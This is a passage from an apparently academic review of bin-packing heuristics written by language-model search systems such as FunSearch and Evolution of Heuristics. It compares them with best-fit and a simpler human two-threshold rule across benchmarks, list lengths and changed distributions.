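| Uniform, 120 items (OR1) | 5.81 | FS1: 5.30 | – |
| Uniform, 250 items (OR2) | 6.06 | FS1: 4.19 | – |
| Uniform, 500 items (OR3) | 5.37 | FS1: 3.11 | – |
| Uniform, 1,000 items (OR4) | 4.94 | FS1: 2.47 | – |
| Weibull, 1,000 items | 4.63 | FSW: 3.66 | 2.18 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.14 | FSW: 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.00 | FSW: 0.37 | 0.56 |

A list in OR4 needs about 400 bins, so best-fit uses about 20 more than necessary and FS1 about 10 more. On lists of 120 items, the length FunSearch trained on, FS1 uses only a quarter of a bin less per list than best-fit. Its advantage grows with length, whereas Hyde's rules, trained on 100-item lists, hardly beat best-fit on very long ones. The language model may not be the reason for this difference, because FunSearch also tried about 20 times as many programs as one of Hyde's runs and selected FS1 on lists of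 250 items.

The Weibull figures can be converted into numbers of bins. The average item size is about 40, so the three kinds of list need about 400, 2,000 and 4,000 bins. FSW wastes about 15, 14 and 15 bins, while best-fit wastes about 19, 83 and 161. FSW seems to waste a roughly fixed number of bins per list, which hardly matters on long lists but is close to what best-fit wastes on short ones.

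These gains are unlikely to be luck. In ten separate FunSearch runs, the resulting rules averaged 0.44% on Weibull lists of 10,000 items, and all ten beat best-fit's 3.90%. The earlier sampling bound for five long training lists gives a more cautious picture. It allows an error of 0.019 bins per item, but FSW saves only about 0.014, so its training score could not have guaranteed that it was better. Fresh lists are much more informative. For two finished rules and five new lists of 10,000 items, the possible error is 0.0066 for each rule, and FSW's advantage is slightly more than twice that. (Both calculations assume that changing one item never changes the total by more than one bin, which may not hold for FSW.)

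### Small changes to the lists

Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the Weibull lists and the capacity of the bins. The table shows excess bins for best-fit, FSW and four rules from versions of their system. The design class is in the first column, and each figure is an average over five lists.

| Rule | 5,000 items, capacity 100 | 1,000 items, capacity 100 | 5,000 items, capacity 500 | 1,000 items, capacity 500 |
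|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fit | 4.08% | 4.87% | 3.91% | 4.50% |
| FSW | 0.80% | 3.78% | 1.47% | 6.75% |
| EoH, all five prompts | 0.80% | 2.24% | 0.78% | 2.13% |
| Two prompts | 0.97% | 4.28% | 1.36% | 5.86% |
| One prompt | 0.99% | 4.13% | 55.48% | 58.17% |
| One prompt, code only | 3.23% | 148.63% | 12.53% | 150.89% |

FSW and EoH tie on the design class, but with 1,000 items and a capacity of 500, FSW does worse than best-fit and EoH does much better. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that EoH generalises well.

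The rules from the reduced versions make me-too conclusions about the system risky.

EoH's good performance at a larger capacity doesn't imply that related rules will also perform well there. The rules from one and two prompts waste nearly the same amount on the design class, 0.99% and 0.97%. At a capacity of 500 and the same list length, one wastes 55.48% and the other 1.36%. A designer with only the design-class scores could not have predicted this difference. Even at the original capacity, the code-only rule uses about two and a half times the necessary number of bins on lists a fifth as long.

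### A benchmark of 6,064 lists

Sim and colleagues objected that such tests covered too few kinds of list. EoH's packing results came from 30 Weibull lists, and FS1's came from 80 lists with uniformly distributed item sizes. Sim and colleagues therefore compared ten rules on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets, with lengths from 27 items to a million. They left out OR1 and OR2 because these were too similar to the lists used to design the rules. They shuffled the items in some datasets because these were meant for offline packing, where all items are available from the start.

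Five of the rules came from language models: FS1, FSW, EoH, FS2 (a shorter FunSearch rule for uniform sizes), and EoC (a code-only rule from Evolution of Heuristics). People designed the other five: first-fit, best-fit, next-fit (which keeps only one bin open), worst-fit (which chooses the emptiest open bin), and almost-worst-fit (which tries the second-emptiest bin first).

Sim and colleagues used three measures:

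- average excess bins, relative to the total size of the items divided by the bin capacity;
- Falkenauer fitness, which rewards very full bins in much the same way as Hyde's fitness formula;
- the percentage of lists on which a rule uses the fewest bins of the ten, counting ties.

Best-fit came first on average excess bins, with the lowest or joint-lowest average on ten of the 12 datasets. In the median dataset, it won or tied on 92% of the lists. FS1 came second overall without being the sole winner on any dataset. Its code behaves much like first-fit when the bins are very large, which probably helps. EoC came fourth and was the best rule on the one Weibull dataset. This is hard to reconcile with the code-only results of Liu and colleagues, and Sim and colleagues note the disagreement.

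FSW used an average of 113.21% more bins than necessary, compared with 5.85% for best-fit. It was the worst rule on every dataset and won only one of 6,064 lists. Short lists may explain part of this, since a fixed excess of about 14 bins matters far more on a list that needs 20 bins than on one that needs 2,000. But FSW also came last on the Weibull dataset, whose lists have a million items and item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution with different parameters.

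A heuristic that does best on most lists sometimes has a higher average excess than another, because a few bad packings can outweigh many good ones. On one dataset, EoH was best or tied for best on 81% of the lists, yet its average excess was 10.3%, compared with 9.6% for best-fit.

### Tuning the constants

The machine-written rules contain constants, such as thresholds and exponents, that might have the wrong values for other lists. Sim and colleagues tuned them with irace, a standard program for choosing parameters, using five new lists from each rule's design class. Over the whole benchmark, average excess bins improved by 0.63% for FS2 and 0.88% for FSW, and worsened by 2.50% for FS1 and 1.01% for EoH. They tried every combination of values in a small range for EoC and found nothing better.

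They conclude that the rules are so specialised that no amount of tuning can help. The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because they tuned the rules on the old design classes and not on the lists where the rules were failing. Tuning also made FS1 worse on its own class, OR4, where its excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, which is worse than best-fit. The original constants were much better, so the tuning procedure evidently missed good values. Five lists may have been too few to tune a rule with 20 constants.

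### Lists that only one rule wins

For a second test, Sim and colleagues searched for lists on which one chosen rule uses fewer bins than each of the other nine. They drew item sizes uniformly between 20 and 100 and used an evolutionary algorithm to rearrange the items. The search found no such lists for next-fit but produced 100 for every other rule, even FSW and worst-fit.

They then ran each rule on the 800 lists built for the other rules and counted how often it came within 1% of the winner. The table compares this with the same measure on the 12 datasets, where it covers only the lists that the rule did not win.

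| Rule | Rank by average excess, 12 datasets | Within 1% of the winner, 12 datasets | Within 1% of the winner, evolved lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fit | 1 | 40% | 12% |
| FS1 | 2 | 30% | 20% |
| EoC | 4 | 13% | 10% |
| FS2 | 8 | 27% | 28% |
| EoH | 8 | 1.3% | 1% |
| FSW | 10 | 0.07% | 0% |

(Sim and colleagues name both FS2 and EoH as eighth, so one of these ranks must be a slip.)

FS2 rises from eighth place to first. Sim and colleagues attribute this to the item sizes, which vary widely among the 12 datasets but follow a single distribution in the evolved lists. FunSearch designed FS1 and FS2 on that same distribution, and these two rules take the top places. This explanation is convincing, but part of the rise comes from the change of measure. FS2 is already third on the 12 datasets by the 1% measure, so it must be close to the winner on many lists and very poor on some others.

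Sim and colleagues also mapped the evolved lists using *instance space analysis*, which represents each problem instance as a point and places instances with similar features close together. They treated each list as a time series, calculated 209 features of it, selected ten and projected these onto two dimensions. Lists on which human-designed rules performed best were mostly separate from those on which machine-designed rules did. The lists for FS1 and FS2 lay in the same region as those for best-fit, while the lists for FSW, EoH and EoC each had their own region. Some separation is expected because the method favours projections that bring out differences in performance. Because all the lists share one distribution of item sizes, the map mainly shows the effects of the items' arrival order.

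### How the test class decides the ranking

FS1 beats best-fit on OR4, FSW beats it on long Weibull lists, FS2 beats it on the evolved lists, and best-fit beats all three on the 12 datasets. Each ranking depends on which lists are chosen and how much each kind counts, so none is correct for every user. *Beyond the Hype* adds up the averages for the datasets, so a dataset of ten lists counts as much as one of 3,840. *From Performance to Understanding* more generally criticizes benchmark averages for usually treating problems as uniformly distributed, and it recommends measuring features of problem classes so that researchers can explain where each algorithm works.

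A user can choose weights that match the lists they expect. Suppose most are Weibull lists of 5,000 items, where FSW has an average excess of 0.69% and best-fit 4.14%, and the rest resemble the benchmark, where FSW averages 113.21% and best-fit 5.85%. FSW's excess is 3.45 percentage points lower than best-fit's on the first kind and 107.36 points higher on the second, so FSW has the lower overall average only if fewer than about 3.1% of the lists, or one in 32, are of the second kind. Best-fit is the better choice for a user who isn't sure of that, even if almost every list so far has come from the design class.

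Sim and colleagues cite a cost of $800 to $1,400 and energy use of 250 to 500 kWh for a FunSearch experiment. FunSearch's supplement gives these estimates for the search for sets of vectors, which took two million programs, so a packing run might cost less. Evolution of Heuristics needs only 2,000 queries. Even $1,400 could be worthwhile for someone with a stable supply of suitable lists. FS1 saves about ten bins on a list of 1,000 uniform items, so at one dollar per bin, it would recover that cost after 140 lists.

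### Routing and newer systems

Evidence from routing is more encouraging. Liu and colleagues designed a rule for the travelling salesman problem on 64 instances, each with 100 cities scattered uniformly over a square. They tested it on instances from TSPLib, a benchmark collection that includes very uneven layouts. On six of these, with 100 to 200 cities, the rule's tours were on average 0.1% longer than the best known. OR-Tools, a widely used solver from Google, averaged 0.9%, and POMO, a neural network trained on the same kind of uniform instances, averaged 2.9%. On bier127, an instance based on 127 beer gardens around Augsburg, the gap was 0.42% for the rule, 0.66% for OR-Tools and 13.72% for POMO.

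This rule has a much easier task than a packing rule. It is part of guided local search, a human-designed method that improves a tour through repeated small changes. The language model wrote only the function that alters the distances when the search gets stuck. If that function guides the search poorly on an unfamiliar map, the local search can still improve the tour for up to a minute, whereas an online packing rule cannot undo a bad placement.

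Newer systems design larger parts of an algorithm. In *DGA2D*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a language model write the steps and rearrange their order. They tested the system on 12 problems, including routing and three-dimensional packing. They report average results for four of them (scheduling, the travelling salesman problem, container loading and a graph problem). On these, the system's gap to the best known results was 9.67 percentage points smaller than that of other language-model systems when all used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 10.96 points smaller with GPT-5.6 Sol.

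Zhao and colleagues tested on instances not used in design, which guards against rules that merely fit their training instances. But they split each problem's instances into the two sets, and the system designs a new algorithm for each problem. The improvement therefore shows that newer systems design better algorithms for a given class, but not that a finished algorithm's performance drops less when the class changes, which is the test FSW failed.

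## A simpler human rule for the same packing problems

The benchmark of 6,064 lists showed that FSW packs unfamiliar lists badly, but did not explain why. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) examined the code and behaviour of FS1, FSW and the EoH rule in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. They then wrote their own rule, which has only two adjustable numbers and performs about as well as the machine-written rules do on their design classes.

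### What FS1 does

FS1 scores each bin by its *gap*, the space that would remain after the item went in. Its design class has items of size 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150.

| Gap | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–21 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99, because even an item of size 100 leaves 50 units free in it. FS1 therefore never leaves a gap of 8 to 21. Herrmann and Pallez describe the excluded range as 7 to 21, but the code allows a gap of exactly 7. FS1 breaks ties by choosing the earliest bin. It thus behaves much like best-fit if the item fits tightly somewhere, and otherwise like first-fit among the bins that would keep at least 22 units free.

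The code splits the gaps from 8 to 21 into six ranges, but the differences between these ranges never affect a packing. Herrmann and Pallez wrote a shorter version that follows the description above and ran both versions on 1,000 lists of 500 items. Both used about 2.0% fewer bins than best-fit.

### Why the list has to be long

FS1 and Hyde's best rule both gain by leaving less space in gaps that are too small for any item. FS1 leaves at most 7 units in such a gap, while best-fit can leave up to 19. Gaps of 20 and 21 units are almost as bad, because only one or two of the 81 possible item sizes fit.

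The drawback is that more bins stay open. A bin with 27 to 100 units free is a tight fit for eight of the 81 item sizes, or about one item in ten. A varied stock of open bins makes a tight fit much more likely. If ten bins had 27, 35, 43 and so on up to 99 units free, every size except 100 would fit tightly into one of them. As with Hyde's rules, building up this stock uses extra bins early on, which probably explains why FSW wastes about 14 bins per list, whatever the list's length.

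Herrmann and Pallez found that best-fit does better on average than FS1 on lists of fewer than about 90 items. FS1's training lists had 120 items, so FS1 was slightly ahead by the end of each list.

In *CHAMP*, Asta, Özcan and Parkes (2016) call this dependence on list length the horizon effect. They evolved packing rules as tables, with a separate score for every combination of item size and free space. In one experiment, with sizes from 1 to 9 and bins of 9, they divided 100,000 training items into 2,000 lists of 50 items, 100 lists of 1,000 or a single list. First-fit and best-fit beat the evolved tables on test lists of 50 items, but all the tables beat them on lists of a million or more. The table trained on the single long list did best on the longest test lists. Because the total number of training items stayed the same, the experiment separates the effect of list length from the effect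 of more data, which Hyde's experiment could not do.

### Reading FSW and EoH

FSW is much harder to understand. For an item of size s and a bin with r units free, it starts from the formula

$$f(s,r)=\frac{(r-c)^2}{s}+\frac{r^2}{s^2}+\frac{r^2}{s^3},$$

where c is the bin capacity. It reverses the sign of the result unless the item fits exactly. It then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin just before it in the program's list, so a bin's final score depends on its neighbour.

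Suppose bins hold 100 units, an item of size 50 arrives, and two open bins have 60 and 80 units free. The final scores depend on which bin comes first.

| Order of the bins | Score of the bin with 60 free | Score of the bin with 80 free | Score of the next empty bin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80, empty | −33.5 | 22.9 | 6.5 | the bin with 80 free |
| 80, 60, empty | −22.9 | −10.6 | 29.4 | the empty bin |

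Nothing about the packing problem justifies this difference. Herrmann and Pallez eventually gave up on deducing FSW's behaviour from its code. Instead, they packed 50,000 items and compared each of FSW's decisions with the one worst-fit would have made. The two often chose the same open bin, but FSW opened a new bin in many cases where worst-fit would have left a gap of less than about 20. In their summary, FSW uses an exact fit if there is one, otherwise uses the emptiest open bin that would keep more than about 20 units free, and otherwise opens a new bin. The number 20 does not appear in the code, and the summary still differs noticeably from what FSW does.

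The EoH rule is easier to analyse because its score depends only on the item and the bin. For an item of size 40 and bins of 100, it ranks gaps of 0 and 1 highest. Gaps of 2 to 26 score less than an empty bin, and gaps of 27 to 59 score slightly more than one. The strategy is the same as FS1's, except that the range of excluded gaps changes with the item's size.

Whether such code counts as interpretable depends on the standard. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* claims only that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, meaning easier to understand than a list of numbers. Herrmann and Pallez require that a user can correctly and efficiently predict what the method will do. FS1 meets that standard and FSW doesn't. In an earlier workshop talk, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, in July 2025, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) were less critical,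 calling the rules interpretable but perhaps not easily so.

Reading the code was more clearly useful in another of FunSearch's problems, the search for sets of vectors. The researchers noticed that one program treated the coordinates symmetrically, so they restricted the search to symmetric sets and improved their result.

### A rule with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez reduced the common strategy to a rule with two thresholds, a and b:

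1. If the item would leave a gap of at most a in some open bin, put it into the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, if it would leave a gap of more than b in some open bin, put it into one of those.
3. Otherwise, open a new bin.

The second step needs a rule for choosing among the roomy bins, and they tried first-fit, best-fit and worst-fit. The table below applies first-fit to a list of five items, with a = 5, b = 24 and bins of capacity 150.

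| Item | Two-threshold rule | Best-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | bin 1, leaving 90 | bin 1, leaving 90 |
| 75 | bin 2, leaving 75 | bin 1, leaving 15 |
| 40 | bin 1, leaving 50 | bin 2, leaving 110 |
| 48 | bin 1, leaving 2 | bin 2, leaving 62 |
| 72 | bin 2, leaving 3 | bin 3, leaving 78 |

The placement of the second item, the 75, determines the outcome. Best-fit puts it in bin 1, leaving 15 units, which is too little space for any item. The two-threshold rule puts it in a new bin, and the last two items then fill both bins almost completely. If the list had ended after the 75, best-fit would have used one bin and the two-threshold rule two.

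### Results

On lists of 500 items from FS1's design class, the rule did best with thresholds a = 5 and b = 24, using 2.1% fewer bins than best-fit, compared with 2.0% for FS1. A list of this length needs a little over 200 bins, so the advantage over FS1 is about a fifth of a bin. Herrmann and Pallez chose these thresholds as the best of many pairs, and such a small advantage could come partly from that choice. But several other pairs did nearly as well, so the result doesn't depend on these exact thresholds.

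They also found a near-tie for Weibull sizes, on lists of 5,000 items with bins of 100. The worst-fit version, with a = 1 and b = 21 or 22 (the paper gives both), used 3.3% fewer bins than best-fit, as did FSW, while EoH used 3.2% fewer. The human rule's clearer advantage over FSW is that it performs this well on much shorter lists.

All their experiments, including the search for thresholds, take a few minutes on a laptop, whereas the systems that wrote the other rules needed thousands or millions of queries to a language model. This comparison leaves out the time that two specialists spent understanding those rules. Once the form of the rule is known, however, the search covers only 11,325 pairs of whole-number thresholds with a below b, for bins of 150. By the earlier sampling bound, about 650 independent lists are enough for an ε of 0.1, compared with about 21,000 for programs of up to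 600 bits.

Herrmann and Pallez also tested other uniform and Weibull distributions. The best of their three versions beat the human-designed baselines and the machine-written rules on all of them. On one Weibull distribution with bins of 500, FSW did so badly that its result did not fit on the chart. But they chose new thresholds for every distribution and left the machine-written rules unchanged. They acknowledge that with fixed thresholds their rule is just as specialised. A fairer test of the design methods would have rerun FunSearch on each distribution, which might have produced equally good rules but with much more computation.

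In their talk, Herrmann and Pallez calculated new thresholds from the distribution of item sizes. They set a to one third of the smallest item size and b to the smallest size plus one. For a minimum of 20, this gives about 7 and 21, which are FS1's thresholds. Weibull sizes have no useful minimum, so they set the threshold for large gaps at the size that 8.4% of items fall below, the same share as for FSW's threshold of 20. Someone who understands why FS1 works can therefore adapt it to new item sizes before packing any lists, while a user who has only the code would have to guess which constants to change.

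### Where the rule fails

Excluding gaps wastes space when there are many very small items. Herrmann and Pallez describe a list on which their rule fills every bin only to c − b, where c is the capacity, even though small items could fill the rest. The rule uses c/(c − b) times as many bins as necessary, which is 150/126 ≈ 1.19 times for c = 150 and b = 24. They present this as the rule's worst case when there are few items.

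The results can be considerably worse, and on lists of any length. If every item has a size from 63 to 72, any two together leave a gap of 6 to 24, so the rule with a = 5 and b = 24 gives each item its own bin. Best-fit packs the items in pairs and needs half as many bins. FS1 also gives each item its own bin when all the sizes are between 65 and 71. All these sizes occur in the design class, but a long list drawn from that class almost never contains only sizes in these ranges.

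Users can predict this failure from the thresholds. A user who expects mostly items of about 65 can see that a gap of 20 is acceptable and choose a smaller b. No comparable calculation from FSW's code would show which lists to avoid.

### Who found the idea

Herrmann and Pallez argue that the language models contributed only empirical optimisation, because the useful pattern was not explicit in the code and emerged from studying the rules' behaviour. This is a fair description of FSW but less fair to FS1, whose code contains both thresholds. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* had already described in words the strategy of using the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight and otherwise leaving more space. Herrmann and Pallez added the exact thresholds, a much simpler rule and a way to adapt it.

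They also suggest that FunSearch's success on these lists looked impressive because hardly anyone had studied them. They know of no earlier research on uniform item sizes with a minimum above zero. But Hyde had evolved rules for FS1's sizes and capacity by 2010, and the tight fits that his best rule accepted correspond to a = 5. Asta and colleagues later evolved a table for the same class, and it beat first-fit, best-fit and worst-fit.

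Özcan and Parkes (2011), in *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics*, had also found the strategy by hand in a much simpler case, with bins of 6 and items of size 2 or 3. Their rule never mixes the two sizes in a bin. It fills practically every bin completely, while best-fit fills them to 92% on average. The two-threshold rule with a = 0 and b = 1 makes the same choices, because mixing the sizes is the only way to leave a gap of 1.

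Özcan and Parkes's best evolved table for items of size 5 to 10 and bins of size 20 filled the bins to 98.4%, compared with 91.5% for best-fit. Its scores were so irregular that they thought a person would be unlikely to design such a rule, but they left open whether a simpler one could do as well. The two-threshold rule matches FS1 on its design class, but Herrmann and Pallez did not compare it with any of these tables.

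None of these comparisons include Sum of Squares either, a rule that people designed in the 1990s for lists of items with whole-number sizes. It needs no thresholds. Whenever the share of space wasted by the best possible packing shrinks toward zero as lists grow, the share wasted by Sum of Squares does too.

This history is poor evidence that people design better packing rules than machines do. Herrmann and Pallez started from machine-written rules, and they concede that knowing that a rule could beat best-fit may have helped them find theirs. A fair contest would give human designers only the item sizes and best-fit's scores. But the study is good evidence that understanding a machine-written rule can be more useful than the rule itself, because people who understand the strategy know when to use it and how to adjust it.

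FunSearch's researchers do not seem to have published a reply. In October 2025, Herrmann and Pallez found 744 papers that cited the FunSearch paper, 91 of which mentioned bin packing, but none that built on the ideas in its packing rules. Later work still uses the old comparisons. *POETS* (2026) compares new rules with first-fit, best-fit and FunSearch on the same Weibull sizes. It trains on lists of 5,000 items and treats lists of 10,000 as a test outside the training distribution, although this strategy works best on longer lists. *Ballad* (2026) uses FSW's code as its starting rule for online bin packing. It calls the formula "handcrafted" and describes the subtraction of neighbouring scores as a smoothing pass.

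## Sets of heuristics and design against hard instances

FSW packs lists well in its design class and badly almost everywhere else. Designers have tried two ways to widen the range of lists that machine-written rules can handle. Some design a small set of rules with different strengths and choose one for each list. Others design a single rule and keep testing it on lists that a program picks because the rule packs them badly.

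### Ten rules instead of one

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EoH-S*, changed Evolution of Heuristics so that it returns a set of ten rules. They give a set H the score

$$F(H)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{h\in H} f_i(h),$$

where m is the number of training instances and $f_i(h)$ is the result of rule h on instance i. For packing, the result is the rule's excess bins, so lower is better. Only the best rule for each instance counts.

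Suppose rule A wastes 3% on each of three lists, B wastes 3.1% on each, and C wastes 1% on the first list and 6% on the others. B has a better average than C, but adding B to A leaves the set's score at 3%. Adding C instead lowers it to (1 + 3 + 3)/3, or about 2.3%.

The search works as follows:

1. A language model writes ten rules, and the program records each rule's result on every training instance.
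2. The program asks the model for ten more. For about half of them, it shows the model the two rules whose results differ most across the instances and asks for something different from both. For the rest, it asks for a revision of one rule, usually one with a good average.
3. From these 20 rules it keeps ten. It takes the rule with the best average first, and then repeatedly adds the one that lowers F(H) most.
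4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has tested 2,000 rules.

Picking one rule at a time works fairly well because adding a rule never makes F(H) worse, and a given rule helps a large set no more than it helps a smaller one contained in it. For ten rules, a theorem in the paper implies that step 3 improves on the best single rule by at least 59% as much as the best ten of the 20 would. This guarantee covers only the training instances. The earlier sampling bound requires about seven times as many of these for a set of ten rules as for a single rule, because there are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten rules from a million.

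When Liu and colleagues replaced step 3 with a rule that kept the heuristics with the best averages, the excess on the training lists rose from 3.26% to 3.73%. The ten best heuristics from ReEvo, a system in which the language model also reflects on earlier results, had an excess of 3.71%.

### What a best-of-ten score assumes

The researchers trained all the machine-written rules in this table on the same 128 Weibull lists, with 200 to 2,000 items and bins of capacity 100, and tested the rules on longer lists and larger bins. For a set of ten rules, the excess on each list is the lowest that any of the ten achieved.

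| Rules | 1,000 items, capacity 200 | 5,000 items, capacity 200 | 10,000 items, capacity 200 | 10,000 items, capacity 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fit | 2.20% | 1.61% | 1.54% | 0.50% |
| EoH, best rule | 2.40% | 1.82% | 1.70% | 0.59% |
| EoH, best ten | 2.16% | 1.58% | 1.52% | 0.51% |
| FunSearch, best ten | 2.00% | 1.53% | 1.23% | 0.38% |
| ReEvo, best ten | 2.03% | 1.25% | 1.08% | 0.49% |
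| EoH-S, all ten | 1.13% | 0.33% | 0.14% | 0.10% |

EoH-S is clearly better than the other sets of ten. Part of its gain over single rules comes from the variety of list lengths in training. The original EoH rule, designed on lists of 5,000 items, has an excess of 0.44% on the lists in the second column, close to that of EoH-S. But on the training lists of 200 to 500 items, its excess is 12.16%, compared with 6.27% for best-fit and 5.15% for EoH-S.

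The comparison with best-fit is unfair because best-fit gets one attempt at each list and EoH-S gets ten. The pharmacy example shows how misleading this can be. When all eight stock patterns are equally likely, every rule for two calls scores 0.75. But 000 is the only pattern on which both the fixed order and the branching order fail, so the better of the two succeeds with probability 0.875. No caller can achieve this with two calls, because following both rules may require calling all three pharmacies, and a selector limited to two calls is itself a rule that scores 0.75.

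For the travelling salesman problem, a user can run all ten rules and keep the shortest tour, which takes ten times as much computation as running one. An online packer can't do this, because placements are final. The packing results for EoH-S are therefore a limit that only a perfect selector could reach, and EoH-S has no selector. A poor selector could make the results much worse by sending even a few unsuitable lists to a rule like FSW.

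The set also did well on tours that the rules build city by city. Its tours were 4.0% longer than a strong solver's for 50 cities and 11.1% longer for 500, compared with 7.9% and 15.7% for the best of the other sets. Over the four sizes tested, its gap to the solver was 27% to 49% smaller, although the paper reports a reduction of 50% to 60%. On BPPLib, a standard library of packing problems, EoH-S beat the next-best set by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points on four of the five groups of lists. On the fifth, the excess fell from 13.8% to 9.5%.

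### Choosing a rule by the features of the list

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do include a selector in *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection*. They divided packing lists into 4,500 subclasses by number of items, shape of the size distribution, order of arrival, bin capacity and average item size relative to capacity. A language model designed a rule for each of 3,150 subclasses, using 30 training lists for each. A subclass could then use a rule from one of its 20 nearest neighbours if that rule did better.

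The remaining 1,350 subclasses served as a test. Given a list from one of them, the system finds the most similar subclasses and chooses one of their rules.

| Method | Excess bins on unseen subclasses |
|---|---|
| Best-fit | 10.85% |
| One EoH rule for all lists | 10.84% |
| Random choice among similar subclasses | 4.95% |
| Choice by a language model | 4.78% |
| Choice by a small neural network | 4.62% |

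Nearly all the gain comes from using a rule designed for similar lists. Choosing carefully among these rules adds at most a third of a percentage point.

The gain is also very uneven. On lists whose items arrive in ascending order, the system beat best-fit by 16.61 percentage points. If ascending, descending and random orders are equally common, the gain on the other two averages only about one point. Best-fit does especially badly on ascending lists. With bins of 10 and items 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, best-fit puts the small items together and needs four bins, while a rule that leaves room for larger items later can pair each 3 with a 7 and needs three.

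To use the system, a packer has to know such features before the first item arrives. The rules also take the length of the list and the current item's position in it as inputs, which would help determine when keeping bins open is worthwhile. A packer may have all this information in a warehouse that packs a known set of orders, but not when the items to come are unknown.

The design used 94,500 training lists and 3,150 searches, which by the paper's timings would take about a year if run one after another. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this takes less time than designing a new rule for every list once there are more than about 3,152 lists to pack. Best-fit needs no design, so most users would have to decide whether the bins saved are worth the computing time.

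### Equal averages, unequal worst cases

A designer who can't predict what kinds of lists will arrive may prefer a rule whose worst results are tolerable. The No Free Lunch theorems don't rule this out, because algorithms with the same average performance can have different worst cases.

If exactly one of the three pharmacies has the medicine, every caller averages two calls across the three possible patterns, but a caller with a fixed order needs three calls on one of them. A caller who shuffles the order before each search expects two calls on every pattern. Someone who knew the fixed order could force three calls by leaving stock only at the last pharmacy, but this would not change the expected number of calls for the caller who shuffles.

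In 1997, Wolpert and Macready described another way two algorithms can differ, the head-to-head minimax distinction. One algorithm has this advantage over another if it wins by some amount on at least one function but never loses by that amount. The next table shows the number of calls needed to find the medicine, leaving out the three patterns on which the two orders tie.

| Values at a, b, c | Order a, b, c | Order b, c, a |
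|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |

Both orders need nine calls in total, as the theorem requires. But the order a, b, c needs two fewer calls than the other order on the first pattern, and at most one more on any other pattern.

This doesn't make a, b, c the best order. By the same reasoning, b, c, a has the advantage over c, a, b, and c, a, b has the same advantage over a, b, c. Wolpert and Macready used small examples to prove that such distinctions exist, but didn't know how common they are.

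### Producing a champion

Wolpert and Macready showed in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005) that some search methods are better than others on average over all possible problems when the task is to produce a champion. The designer plays a number of training games and then commits to one strategy as the champion, which is scored by its worst payoff against any opponent. In one of their examples, the strategies are sorting algorithms and the opponents are lists to sort. Packing fits the same setup, with packing rules as the strategies and lists of items as the opponents.

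The original No Free Lunch theorem requires a score that depends only on the values found during the search. A champion's score also depends on opponents it has not yet played, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Suppose each of three packing rules, A, B and C, either passes or fails on each of two lists. The designer may run three tests and wants to choose a rule that passes on both lists. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible tables of results.

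- One designer always tests A on both lists and then B on the first. The champion is A if it passed both tests, otherwise B if it passed its test, and otherwise C.
- Another designer drops A if it fails on the first list. If B then passes on the first list, the saved test goes to B on the second, and a failure there makes C the champion. In all other cases, this designer makes the same choice as the first.

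The second designer's champion passes on both lists in 36 of the 64 cases, compared with 34 for the first designer's. The second designer never does worse, and this advantage requires no knowledge of the lists. A single bad result can rule out a candidate for champion, after which further tests of it are wasted.

The advantage is small and guarantees little about the champion. Wolpert and Macready point out that a designer can't be sure the champion will avoid the worst possible payoff without trying every response an opponent could make, which for a packing rule would mean every list. They also show that the theorems still hold for typical biological coevolution, in which species adapt to one another and nobody picks a champion, provided the same combination of strategies and population levels never recurs.

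### Searching for lists that a rule packs badly

Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, design packing rules in a similar way. Their stated goal is the rule

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h}\ \min_{s'\in\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(S)}\mathrm{eval}(h,s'),$$

where S is the set of training lists, $\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(S)$ contains every list within distance ε of one of them, and a higher value of eval means a better packing. The distance is the average absolute difference between the entries of two vectors that describe the lists. If these vectors hold the frequencies of the 200 possible item sizes, ε = 0.002 lets up to a fifth of the items change size, and ε = 0.01 is no limit at all.

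The program starts with five Weibull lists of 5,000 items and evolves rules much as EoH does. Every five generations, it searches for a list that the current best rule packs badly:

1. It generates eight candidate distributions of item sizes. Each is the average training distribution plus a weighted mixture of nine shapes, such as uniform, bimodal and a single peak.
2. If a candidate lies more than ε from the nearest training list, the program shrinks the difference to exactly ε.
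3. It draws a list from each distribution, packs it with the rule and recombines the candidates that produced the worst packings.
4. After four rounds, it adds the worst list to the training set and scores all the rules again.

The search for hard lists doesn't use the language model, so a whole run takes about two hours and costs less than two dollars.

In practice, the program doesn't optimise the stated goal. Liu and colleagues score rules by their average over the growing training set, because the minimum made the selection depend too much on single outliers. Each search tries only 32 lists, so it is unlikely to find the worst one. It also selects lists with a large excess over the lower bound, which may mean only that the list is impossible to pack well. If every item is slightly larger than half a bin, every rule has an excess of nearly 100%. Searching for lists on which the rule falls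 far behind best-fit would avoid this.

### Results under changed distributions

The tests used 60 sets of five lists, covering five distributions, three lengths and four bin capacities. The table gives the excess bins for lists of 5,000 items and a bin capacity of 200. For EoH-S, it shows only the best rule from the set.

| Rule | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
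|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fit | 1.72% | 2.80% | 1.91% | 0.30% | 3.01% | 1.95% |
| EoH | 5.18% | 6.31% | 1.32% | 5.30% | 5.77% | 4.78% |
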